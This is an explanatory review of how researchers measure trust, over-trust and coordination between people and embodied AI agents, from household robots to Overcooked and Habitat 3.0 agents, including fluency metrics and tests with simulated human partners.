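# Measuring Coordination and Trust Between People and Embodied AI Agents

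## What do coordination, trust and over-trust mean when the AI has a body?

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a physical robot or a body in a simulated or virtual world. Anyone who works beside one has to fit their movements to the agent's and decide how much of the work to leave to it. Researchers in robotics, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have developed measures of both.

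Suppose a woman and a household robot are clearing the kitchen after dinner. She scrapes the plates and hands them to the robot, which loads them into the dishwasher. It loads 99 of every 100 plates without trouble, but breaks 20 of every 100 wine glasses. In the month she has owned it, she has seen it handle hundreds of plates and hardly any glasses. Tonight, with guests in the next room, she hands it six wine glasses one after another and turns her back.

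Robots that do such work began to reach homes in 2026. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher in a model apartment in Wuhan, and reports that the first 100 of its kind have entered household testing. In San Francisco, according to CBS News, Tau Robotics hires out humanoids for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. The headline of Merritt (2026), *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, also says that the machine "still needs help", so its owner has to judge when it needs that help.

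Coordination means fitting two partners' actions together in time, space and purpose so that a shared task gets done. In the kitchen, timing fails when she stands holding a plate while the arm finishes with the last one. Coordination in space fails when they both reach for the dishwasher door at once, and coordination of purpose fails when the robot racks a pan she meant to keep out for the soup. None of this depends on what she thinks of the robot. Coordination and trust need separate measures because the two can work together smoothly even when she is trusting the robot with glasses that will end up broken.

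### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Researchers usually start from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on machines. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The woman would have no need to trust the robot if she knew for certain what it would do with each glass, or if broken glass didn't matter to her.

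By defining trust as an attitude, Lee and See settled a dispute between earlier writers who had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and those who had defined it as the state of vulnerability itself. They used an older psychological scheme to order these definitions, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The woman believes that the robot has a steady grip. She feels that she can leave the glasses to it, and that feeling is her trust. Handing them over is reliance, the observable act of depending on the agent by following it, accepting what it does or delegating to it.

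Circumstances can lead a person to rely on a robot more or less than her trust in it would suggest. With a broken wrist, she may leave the glasses to a robot she thinks is clumsy because nobody else is there to wash them. She may also wash up by hand next to a robot she trusts entirely, because she likes doing it. Lee and See mention people who don't use automation because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. They also cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people neglected automated aids more than human ones, even though their self-reports suggested that they preferred the automated ones.

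Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add further causes from their review of the field. Busy people may rely on a machine because they have no attention to spare, while people who see a high risk tend to rely on themselves. An operator also tends to hand over control when trust in the machine exceeds confidence in doing the job by hand. How often the woman delegates is therefore only weak evidence of her trust unless the experimenter has controlled the other things that might have influenced her.

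### Setting trust against performance

Trustworthiness is how well the agent performs in the situation at hand. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, use the word more broadly, for how far a robot's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance, but they also treat trust as a property of the person and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See plot it on a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Over-trust, which is trust that exceeds what the agent's trustworthiness warrants, lies above the diagonal, and under-trust, which they call distrust, lies below it.

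A single point on that graph can mislead. If the robot handles 95 plates and 5 wine glasses in an average week, its overall success rate is about 98 per cent, and an owner who expects 98 per cent looks perfectly calibrated. But the robot's success rate on glasses is only 80 per cent, so her expectation is 18 points too high for them. If each glass breaks independently of the others, the chance that all six survive the evening is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent.

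Lee and See use "functional specificity" to describe trust that follows a machine's separate functions rather than the machine as a whole. Temporal specificity describes trust that follows changes over time, as when an owner trusts a robot less while its gripper is greasy. They distinguish both from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user with poor resolution, who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at 60 or 90 per cent of its grasps.

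The standard terms for inappropriate use of automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. People soon switch off a robot that halts and beeps at every shadow, for example. A third term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the people who work with the result. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

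Over-trust can lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but trust is an attitude, while misuse and disuse are behaviours. Experimenters mostly observe over-reliance, where people follow an agent when it is wrong, and infer over-trust from it. That inference would be wrong for the woman with the broken wrist, who relies on the robot for a task she knows it does badly.

### What a body changes

These terms come from work on autopilots, alarms and process controllers. A robot in a kitchen raises new problems for them, most obviously because its errors can injure people. A wrong recommendation on a screen does harm only if somebody acts on it, but a robot arm that misjudges a distance can hit the person next to it. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore consider one kind of miscalibration more serious than the other. A person who overestimates a robot may meet unexpected physical contact, while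 a person who underestimates it only misses out on useful abilities. Because experimenters may not let a robot hurt a volunteer, studies of over-trust use mild or staged dangers, such as mock evacuations.

The partners also share space and time. People often either accept or reject a decision aid's advice, but the woman in the kitchen relies on the arm continuously and to varying degrees. Her reliance shows in how close she stands, how often she glances at the arm and whether she pulls her hand back. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want studies to record interventions, unnecessary avoidance and protective withdrawal.

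A robot's movement communicates, whether or not the designer meant it to. When the arm pauses over the rack, the woman cannot tell whether it is being careful, giving way to her, replanning or failing. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if a person who already knows the goal would expect that path, and legible if a person who does not know the goal can work it out from the motion so far. They score legibility as the probability an observer assigns to the robot's true goal, averaged over the movement with the most weight on the early moments. The two properties can conflict. If the arm swings wide to the left, an observer can tell early on that it is heading for the glass cupboard and not the sink, but nobody would have expected that route.

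A robot's appearance can also raise trust before the robot has done anything. People apply social norms and stereotypes to machines, a pattern researchers call "Computers Are Social Actors". In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) review evidence that a male or female voice is enough to trigger stereotypes about a computer, and that people approved more of robots whose apparent gender or personality fitted the job, such as an introverted security robot. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased trust in robots, but they point out that softness doesn't guarantee limited force or reliable control. A trust questionnaire given on the first day may therefore mostly measure people's reaction to the robot's exterior.

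A body in a virtual world raises fewer of these problems because it cannot physically injure anyone. It still moves, gets in the way and has an appearance, so most results about timing, legibility and social response still apply, though results about fear and physical risk may not.

### The kinds of evidence

Kohn and colleagues treat trust as a latent variable, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can record. They found thirty measures of trust in the literature on automation and sorted them into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. Studies of embodied agents use all three types, together with task records and interviews.

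Task records, such as completion times, errors, collisions and seconds spent waiting, show how well the person and agent did the task. Questionnaires ask people to rate the agent or their own trust in it. Behavioural measures track whether people delegate to the agent, follow its advice, check its work or take over. Researchers can record bodily signals, such as skin conductance, heart rate, gaze and brain activity, without stopping the task to ask a question. Interviews let people give their reasons in their own words.

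These five measures capture different things. Questionnaires come closest to measuring the attitude, but people may not know how much they trust the agent. In the scheme that Kohn and colleagues adopt, behaviour shows the risks a person takes with the agent, which depend on the situation as well as on trust. Skin conductance and heart rate also respond to perceived risk, so a person's pulse may race near a moving robot arm because they doubt the robot or simply because there are knives nearby. Kohn and colleagues are wary of inferring trust from a team's score, because a skilled person can get the right result while ignoring the machine. They also use "reliance" narrowly, for leaving a system to run, and "compliance" for acting on its advice or alarms. The wider sense of reliance covers both.

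### Why over-trust needs a test of the robot

The woman might have a neighbour whose robot breaks only one wine glass in 100. The neighbour gives the same questionnaire answers, hands over glasses just as readily and has the same calm pulse. Only the neighbour's trust is warranted, because the neighbour's robot is better. Evidence about a person can in principle reveal trust, because trust is a state of that person. Over-trust is a relation between that state and what the agent can do, so establishing it also requires evidence about the agent.

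Researchers sometimes try to identify over-trust from people's answers alone. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, surveyed 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment, after showing them short videos of the technology. They treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible over-trust and the bottom of the scale as under-trust. They present this reading as tentative and say it depends on context, but they did not measure how well either system worked. Complete trust would be justified in a payment system that never failed. A person's general disposition towards automation is no more reliable as a sign of over-trust. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's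 failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not show whether it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Those who trusted their system more also tended to think their trust better matched its performance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. Users who trusted far too much would give the same answers as well-calibrated users. Rehman states that the survey captured only perceived calibration, and that measuring actual calibration requires independent evidence of how the system performs.

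That evidence depends on an agreed standard of success. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration makes sense only where someone can say which outputs are correct and the standard doesn't change, and that researchers have applied the idea to decisions where neither is true. They write about decision aids, but the point also applies to a robot in a kitchen. An experimenter can check whether the robot broke a glass, but whether the leftover rice was worth keeping is a matter of taste, so if an owner lets the robot throw it out, an experimenter has no way to score that as over-trust. The formulas that turn ratings and choices into an index of over-trust all need tasks whose outcomes can be judged correct or incorrect.

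A single test of the robot will not stay accurate for long. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, criticizes much research for still reducing trust to one overall rating, although calibration changes as people learn. The robot also changes. Pagliarani and colleagues note that its software may improve while the owner's understanding of it remains the same as on the first day, or its hardware may wear while months of uneventful use make the owner more confident. Researchers who follow a household over a year therefore have to retest the robot each time they question the owner.

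## How can one tell whether a person and an embodied agent coordinate well?

The simplest way for an experimenter to judge how well the woman and her robot work together is to check whether the dishes are clean, how long the job took, how many glasses broke and how often the partners collided. These outcome measures matter because a pair that keeps failing at its task isn't coordinating well in any useful sense. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the pair coordinated, since the kitchen could be just as clean if the woman had done all the work herself and walked around a robot that stood still.

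### Good results without cooperation

Even a count of collisions depends on how the experimenter defines a collision. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) defines one as any moment when the person and the robot come closer than a set distance, so the count can rise without any contact.

Average completion times mislead when they include failed attempts. Suppose one robot finishes every run in 60 seconds, while another finishes half its runs in 60 seconds and gives up on the rest after 20. The second robot has the better average, at 40 seconds. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) includes unsuccessful trials in its time and cost figures, so it does not treat lower values alone as evidence of greater efficiency.

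A team can also finish quickly when one partner does nearly everything. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) describes a physical task with two functions, positioning and force control. The experimenters assigned each function to either the person or the robot and tested all four combinations. The pairs finished fastest when the robot had both functions, so judging collaboration by time alone would favor the arrangement that left the person the least to do. People felt less autonomous when they gave up a function, especially positioning.

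One test is to compare the team with each partner working alone. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026), a framework for people and AI agents who analyse data together, requires that L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)), where L is the loss, a quantity the experimenter wants to keep small, such as minutes or broken glasses. If a woman clears a kitchen in 20 minutes alone, a robot takes 50, and together they take 20, the team fails the test because she had to work around the robot and saved no time. The framework also counts how often the person has to step in, because the final result doesn't show how much effort the collaboration took.

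A team can pass this test and still coordinate badly. If the two divided the dishes perfectly and never got in each other's way, they would finish in a little over 14 minutes. If they take 16 minutes, they are faster than the woman alone but lose time to poor coordination.

People also compensate for weak partners. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Who is Helping Whom?* about a cooking game in which one player can prepare and serve all the soup while the other stands idle. Both players receive the same score, so a high score may reflect the person's skill rather than the agent's.

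### Measuring the timing

To assess how a pair worked together, many researchers use the measures Guy Hoffman codified for fluency, which is how smoothly the partners' actions mesh. Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019) covers four objective measures. Human idle time is the share of the task during which the person does nothing, and robot idle time is the same for the robot. Concurrent activity is the share during which both are active. Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's follow-up action.

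Suppose a woman washes roasting tins and sets them on a rack, and a robot dries them and puts them away. The job lasts 100 seconds. She is active in seconds 0–40 and 55–100, and the robot is active in seconds 0–30 and 50–90.

| Seconds | Woman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | active | active |
| 30–40 | active | idle |
| 40–50 | idle | idle |
| 50–55 | idle | active |
| 55–90 | active | active |
| 90–100 | active | idle |

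Human idle time is 15 per cent, from second 40 to second 55. Robot idle time is 30 per cent, with 20 seconds in the middle and 10 at the end. Both partners are active for 30 seconds at the start and 35 later on, so concurrent activity is 65 per cent. The person sets a tin on the rack at second 40 and the robot picks it up at second 50, so the functional delay is 10 seconds. If the robot had started reaching for the tin at second 37, while she was still putting it down, the delay would have been minus 3 seconds. A negative delay means one partner anticipated the other.

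An observer with a stopwatch can measure the idle times and the overlap without understanding the task, but to measure functional delay, the observer needs to know which actions depend on which.

*MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) proposed two more measures. Concurrent inactivity is the time when both partners are idle, here the 10 seconds from 40 to 50. Resource delay is the time between the moment a partner is ready to use something and the moment it becomes available. The robot runs out of work at second 30 and the next tin reaches the rack at second 40, so the resource delay is 10 seconds. For the first half of its 20-second wait in the middle, then, the robot had no tin to pick up. For the second half the tin was there but the robot was slow to start, and this is the only part of the wait that a faster robot would shorten.

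Collecting these numbers takes some work. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of robot small talk, marked the person's working time by hand and timed the robot from the start to the end of each request it carried out. Researchers have to decide whether a person looking for the next part is working or idle, and laboratories differ on this.

Percentages of idle time and concurrent activity from two laboratories are hard to compare unless both publish their coding rules. *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an assembly task in which the person was idle for 24.33 per cent of the time, the robot for 30.83 per cent and both together for 3.86 per cent. Under the definitions above, concurrent activity equals 100 minus the two idle times plus the time when both are idle, which gives about 49 per cent. The reported figure is 30.74 per cent.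 The researchers evidently distinguished active from idle time in some other way, and they counted the robot's perception of the scene as idle time.

### Do people notice?

Hoffman tested whether these measures match what people perceive. He showed online participants videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns moving objects in a shared workspace, and asked how fluent the interaction seemed. Isaacson and colleagues report that functional delay correlated most strongly with the ratings, with longer delays receiving lower ratings. Human idle time also correlated with the ratings, but robot idle time and concurrent activity did not.

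Surprisingly, viewers rated the team as more fluent when the person was idle for longer. Hoffman tentatively suggested that viewers saw the chance to rest as a benefit of the collaboration.

Hoffman's questionnaire has eight statements. Viewers say how far they agree that the team worked fluently, that the robot contributed to this fluency, that it was committed to the team's success and that its contribution to that success was important. They also say how far they agree that the robot was trustworthy, unintelligent and uncooperative, and that the human was the team's most important member. The statement about the human was the weakest indicator and correlated with none of the timing measures, so Hoffman suggested that later studies could drop it.

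Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real person and a Sawyer robot arm. They made five sets of three videos, each set varying the timing in a different way, and about 50 online workers rated each set on Hoffman's eight statements. Of the 40 resulting analyses, 33 favoured the conclusion that timing made no difference.

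The clearest exception was the set of videos in which concurrent activity rose from 28 to 49 per cent and the time when both partners were idle fell from 5 to 3 per cent. With these changes, viewers agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently together, and the data were about 18 times as likely if the videos made a difference as if they didn't. The robot seemed more cooperative and seemed to contribute more to fluency when functional delays were shorter, but these ratios were only about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. More human idle time did not raise the fluency ratings. Weiss and colleagues describe this result as support for previous findings, although Hoffman had found a correlation.

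These null results have limits. In the videos that varied human idle time, the person was idle for between 73 and 86 per cent of the task, so no viewer saw a busy person. The viewers also took no part in the task, so they lost nothing when the robot was late. Isaacson and colleagues suspect that an idle robot affects the person working beside it much more than it affects someone watching a simulation.

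In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023) had 30 people work with a real robot arm. Each person adjusted the speed, position and release force of its handovers by repeatedly choosing between two versions, as in an eye test. The handovers became more fluent after the adjustment, and different people chose different settings. The paper also cites an earlier study by Cakmak and colleagues in which people preferred handovers learned from human examples to planned ones that were more efficient by objective measures.

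Of the four measures, functional delay still has the best support as a guide to perceived fluency, but the evidence is too thin for researchers to time a team without also asking its human member. People's ratings of a robot partner also depend on more than its timing. In *Designing for Difference* (Livanec, Londoño et al., 2025), 112 people watched videos of a person and a "robot" (a person in a bodysuit) unpacking groceries. They rated antisocial behaviour lowest, and were more positive about scenes in which the robot handed items to the person than scenes in which it left them on the table.

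The questionnaire has weaknesses too. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) lists it as meeting 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale. The missing steps include a factor analysis, which would test whether the eight statements measure one thing. One statement is about trust, so correlating the whole scale with a trust questionnaire partly correlates trust with itself. The database also prints that statement with "untrustworthy" where Weiss and colleagues have "trustworthy", and anyone who scores it in the wrong direction will give lower fluency scores to people who report more trust.

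Newer questionnaires have been developed more thoroughly. *Development and validation of the fluency in human-robot interaction scale* (Paliga and Pollak, 2021) treats the human, the robot and the team as separate sources of fluency. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers scales for perceived cooperativity and for how much people see themselves and the AI as a team.

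### When waiting is right and overlap is waste

In ordinary situations, a fluent team can have a lot of idle time and little concurrent activity, although researchers commonly assume the opposite. For example, a person should stand still while a robot carries a knife across the kitchen. A robot may also stop because its safety rules forbid it to move while a person is within reach. Removing those rules would reduce its idle time but make it less safe.

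*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) counts idle time only when a person could have moved, which excludes waiting that the task requires. The measure still includes time when a person could move but sensibly prefers not to. Two team members labelled 452 videos, with some overlap between their shares, and agreed well (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

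A person and a robot can work at the same time without achieving anything useful. If the woman and the robot both wipe the same clean counter for a minute, their concurrent activity is 100 per cent. Concurrent activity can even rise because the robot gets worse. Suppose that in the 100-second example the robot works more slowly and takes until second 100 to do what it had finished by second 90. Robot idle time falls from 30 to 20 per cent and concurrent activity rises from 65 to 75 per cent, although the pair has achieved nothing more.

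The kind of task also matters. *Grip-that-there* (2021) compared ways of dividing work between a person and a robot, and found more concurrent activity in a task that required close coordination than in one where the partners could work separately. The researchers had reason to expect the reverse, since coordination usually involves waiting. They suggest that the separate task left fewer opportunities for overlap because the robot was slower than the user. A difference in overlap between two experiments may therefore come from the tasks or the robot's speed, even if the partners coordinated equally well.

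Functional delay has a similar flaw, because a robot can lower it by acting too soon. A robot that grabs a tin before the woman has let go and one that has its gripper waiting underneath may both have a functional delay of minus 3 seconds. People seem to tolerate some mistakes caused by acting too soon. In *Human-Robot Teamwork*, an undated talk, Hoffman described a construction task in which participants preferred a robot that anticipated them, even though it made errors and the team became no more efficient. But *Learning to Assist* (2026) treats premature action as highly undesirable in robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Researchers who report negative delays should also report how many early starts were false starts.

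### Tracing who helped whom

Two partners can both be busy, with no delays, and still make no use of each other's work. Biswas and colleagues therefore look for cases where one partner's action made the other's possible. They study *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it with the soup and deliver it.

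The analysis first turns the record of a game into simple facts about each moment, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready". It describes every action by the facts that must be true before a player can take it and the facts it makes true or false. For example, putting an onion on the counter makes it true that an onion is on the counter, which must be true before a player can pick that onion up.

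A program then goes through the game and checks whether one player needed something the other player had earlier made true. If so, the two actions form an interdependence, with a giver and a receiver. Formally, add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action), meaning every fact the giver's action adds must be a precondition of the receiver's action.

Many such exchanges achieve nothing, as when two players pass an onion back and forth. To be constructive, an interdependence must also involve an object that ends up as part of the goal and does not travel in a loop. This second condition means that the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver has not already held it in that state. For example, the exchange is constructive if the woman puts an onion on the counter and the agent drops it into a pot of soup that they later serve.

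The rule against loops would exclude some real help. In an extended version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues give the example of a nurse in a rescue team who hands over a medical kit to free her hands, then takes it back and treats a victim with it. They solve this by recording the kit's state as "passed temporarily", so that it doesn't return in the same state. Somebody has to foresee such cases and write them into the task description, which is feasible in a game with a handful of objects but much harder in a real kitchen.

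### High scores with little cooperation

Biswas and colleagues used the method to test the agents COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP with people. All four learn by playing with a varied population of simulated partners. Their designers aim for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner the agent never trained with, and have mainly judged the agents by the team's reward. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and the other 31 for the final study.

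The teams played in two kitchens. In the forced kitchen, neither player can make soup alone, because one can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pots. In the optional kitchen, either player can make soup alone, though passing onions across the central counter is faster. The table gives the averages for teams of one person and one agent.

| Agent | Optional kitchen: reward | Optional kitchen: constructive interdependencies | Forced kitchen: reward | Forced kitchen: constructive interdependencies |
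|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 44.10 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

Reward and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation, but only 0.19 in the one where cooperation was optional. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a fair proxy for cooperation when the task requires it, but a poor one otherwise.

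The high correlation is less informative than it looks, because a team in the forced kitchen can't score without cooperating. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. This fits the table, where every agent's reward in that kitchen is about five times its number of constructive interdependencies. The result from the optional kitchen is the one that matters for a household robot, because the robot's owner can usually do the job alone.

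Games between two copies of the same agent show more clearly that pairs with the same reward can coordinate to different degrees. In the optional kitchen, pairs of COLE agents and pairs of HSP agents both earned a reward of 120, but the COLE pairs averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pairs averaged 1.82.

The researchers also counted openings, which are actions a partner could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter. The agents failed to use 70 to 98 per cent of their human partners' openings in the optional kitchen, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in the forced kitchen. Some of those openings may not have been intended for the agent, since a person may put an onion down just to free their hands. A test with a scripted partner removes that doubt, because the partner was programmed to put onions down only for the agent to use. COLE ignored 89 per cent of the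 scripted partner's openings, MEP ignored 76 per cent, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them.

Partners can coordinate well and still score low on interdependence. Biswas and colleagues count only cases where one partner's action helps the other's. Two cooks score zero if they agree to make soup separately, one on the left and one on the right, and stay out of each other's way. The woman and her robot would also score zero if she washed the glasses while it loaded the plates, which may be their best arrangement. When the count is low in a task that people can do alone, the experimenter should check whether the partners divided the work or one of them did most of it.

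A high count of constructive interdependence does not guarantee a better team either. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for it to the training reward for FCP, MEP and HSP. The agents learned to produce more of it, but their task reward stayed about the same.

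## Do tests with simulated partners predict how an agent works with people?

The four cooking agents that Biswas and colleagues tested all learned the game from simulated partners, and developers mostly test such agents with simulated partners too. A human proxy is a program that stands in for a person in training or testing.

Simulated partners are attractive mainly because they cost less than human volunteers. A developer who updates a robot's software every night cannot bring in thirty people every morning to test it, but can run a thousand games with a simulated partner. The simulated partner also follows the same rules in every laboratory, whereas people tire, learn and differ from one another. Testing in simulation also avoids the risk of a robot injuring someone.

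These savings matter little if the agent that does best with simulated partners does badly with people. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), tests with simulated partners are standard in the field, but researchers rarely check directly whether agents rank the same way with people.

### Building a stand-in for a person

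One way to make a proxy is to imitate recorded play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games of Overcooked in each kitchen. They then trained a neural network to predict a player's next move from the state of the game, a method called behaviour cloning. The cloned players sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes them move at random after three time steps in the same place. Cloned players are prone to such failures because they have learned only from situations in the recordings.

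A developer can also write the partner's behaviour by hand. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) scripted some of the simulated people in their virtual houses. One moved both objects in the task, two moved only one object each, and one stood still. Scripts are easy to repeat, but they contain only the behaviour the developer thought of.

The newest method is to prompt a language model to play the person, as Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) did in *PARTNR*. The model reads a description of the house and of what has happened so far, then picks the next action. This requires no recordings or scripts, but *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants may not reliably replace people and can behave differently when the model or the prompt changes. Researchers have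 tried to validate simulated participants by asking judges to tell a model's answers from a person's, one of several approaches that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews. A simulated participant could pass that test and still be a poor predictor of how well a robot works with its owner.

The choice of simulated partner can decide how well an agent appears to coordinate. In simulations for *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a planner based on a language model completed 60 per cent of its runs when the same kind of planner controlled its partner. It completed none with a partner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward), although two agents trained this way always succeeded when paired with each other. Each pairing had only ten runs.

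### What the cooking game taught developers

Much of what researchers know about proxies comes from Overcooked. Before 2019, developers had trained very strong players of competitive games through self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play suits competition better than cooperation, because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, while a partner's mistake hurts both of them, especially if the agent has never trained with a partner who makes it.

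The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a cloned human player. In one kitchen with two pots, they had learned to use only the top pot, and would stand waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one. Another agent, trained with a cloned player, used both pots and scored far better. To keep the test fair, the researchers trained it with one clone and tested it with another made from different recordings.

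They then paired 60 people with the agents. The agent trained with a clone outscored the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was significant overall, but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents. These agents always carried soup along the same route, even when somebody was standing in the way. People worked this out and kept clear, which the clone couldn't do.

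Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, looked for a way to train a good partner without recording anybody. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately through self-play, each from a different random starting point. Since they never meet, they can settle on different habits, such as passing a partner on the left or on the right.
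2. Save three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from the point at which it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
3. Freeze the 96 partners so that they learn nothing more.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool, and reward it for the team's score. The partners cannot adjust to the new agent, so it has to adjust to them.

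Strouse and colleagues first tested the agents with simulated partners, treating these tests as an easy way to choose agents for the human study. Then 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners, and said after every two games which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred that agent to all the others.

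Tests with the proxies also correctly showed that one part of the method was important. When the researchers left the untrained and half-trained versions out of the pool, the new agent's deliveries with a cloned human player fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and its score with people dropped significantly too.

The proxies could not have predicted everything people reported. People significantly preferred an agent that had trained with a clone to one from a group of agents that had trained together, even though they delivered about as much soup with each. A developer who saw only the scores would rate the two agents about equally.

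The pool also lacked partners whose preferences differ from the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game in which onion soup is the efficient choice, but a person who dislikes onions may want to cook tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiled that person's plan, because partners trained only for reward all learn to make onion soup. Later methods build the pool differently. GAMMA, the agent in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), trains with partners produced by a generative model, which can learn from small amounts of human play as well as from simulated players. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), people gave GAMMA an average coordination rating of 3.68, against 5.01 for a newer agent.

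### Three tests with simulated bodies

Habitat 3.0 is closer to a home than Overcooked, where players move one square at a time on a flat grid. It simulates furnished houses in three dimensions, where a person and a four-legged Spot robot carry two objects to their places. Puig and colleagues trained the robot in several ways and tested each version with ten simulated partners, about two thirds of them new to that robot. They then tested two of the robots with people: Learn-Single, which had trained with one partner, and Plan-Pop3, which had trained with three scripted partners who between them moved either object or both. Thirty people steered the human figure with a keyboard and mouse, for ten runs alone and ten with each robot.

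PARTNR uses the same simulator for a much wider range of chores, with 100,000 tasks in everyday language. Some must be done in order, such as taking the candles off the dining table before bringing the plates. Others include steps only the person can do, such as washing dishes. Chang and colleagues had 129 people attempt tasks alone, in pairs and with a robot. A language model planned the robot's actions. They tested a large model working from a prompt and a smaller one, fine-tuned on the large model's successful runs, that ran 8.6 times as fast. Both are Llama 3.1 models from 2024, so the scores don't show what a robot with a current model could do, but they can still show how well tests with a simulated partner predicted results with people.

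*Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added physics by having two players push and drag objects into a goal area in a two-dimensional world where weight, shape and friction affect how objects move. One player can move a small item, but a large one takes two, and a long one has to turn at the right moment to fit through a gap. The researchers measured completed deliveries, how long a player waited for help with a large item, and how well the two players' forces aligned.

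To make proxies, Kang and colleagues recorded over 1,000 games by 36 students and split the recordings into two groups by player. They trained agents on each group and paired them with agents trained on the other, so every agent met a style of play absent from its training data. They compared a standard imitation method, Diffusion Policy, with their own method, BASS, which adds variations in the partner's behaviour during training and predicts the results of several possible actions before choosing one. Then 32 people played with both kinds of agent.

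The table compares the results, with each pair of numbers in the same order as the agents' names.

| Test | Agents | Measure | With proxies | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puig and colleagues | Learn-Single / Plan-Pop3 | Speed relative to the partner working alone | 106% / 102% | 134% / 123% |
| | | Share of objects the robot moved | 45% / 53% | 36% / 44% |
| | | Tasks completed | 51% / 72% | 100% / 100% |
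| | | Runs with a collision | 25% / 17% | 12% / 13% |
| Chang and colleagues | Large model / fine-tuned model | Tasks completed | 73% / 70% | 91% / 92% |
| | | Steps taken | 3,295 / 3,229 | 4,268 / 3,443 |
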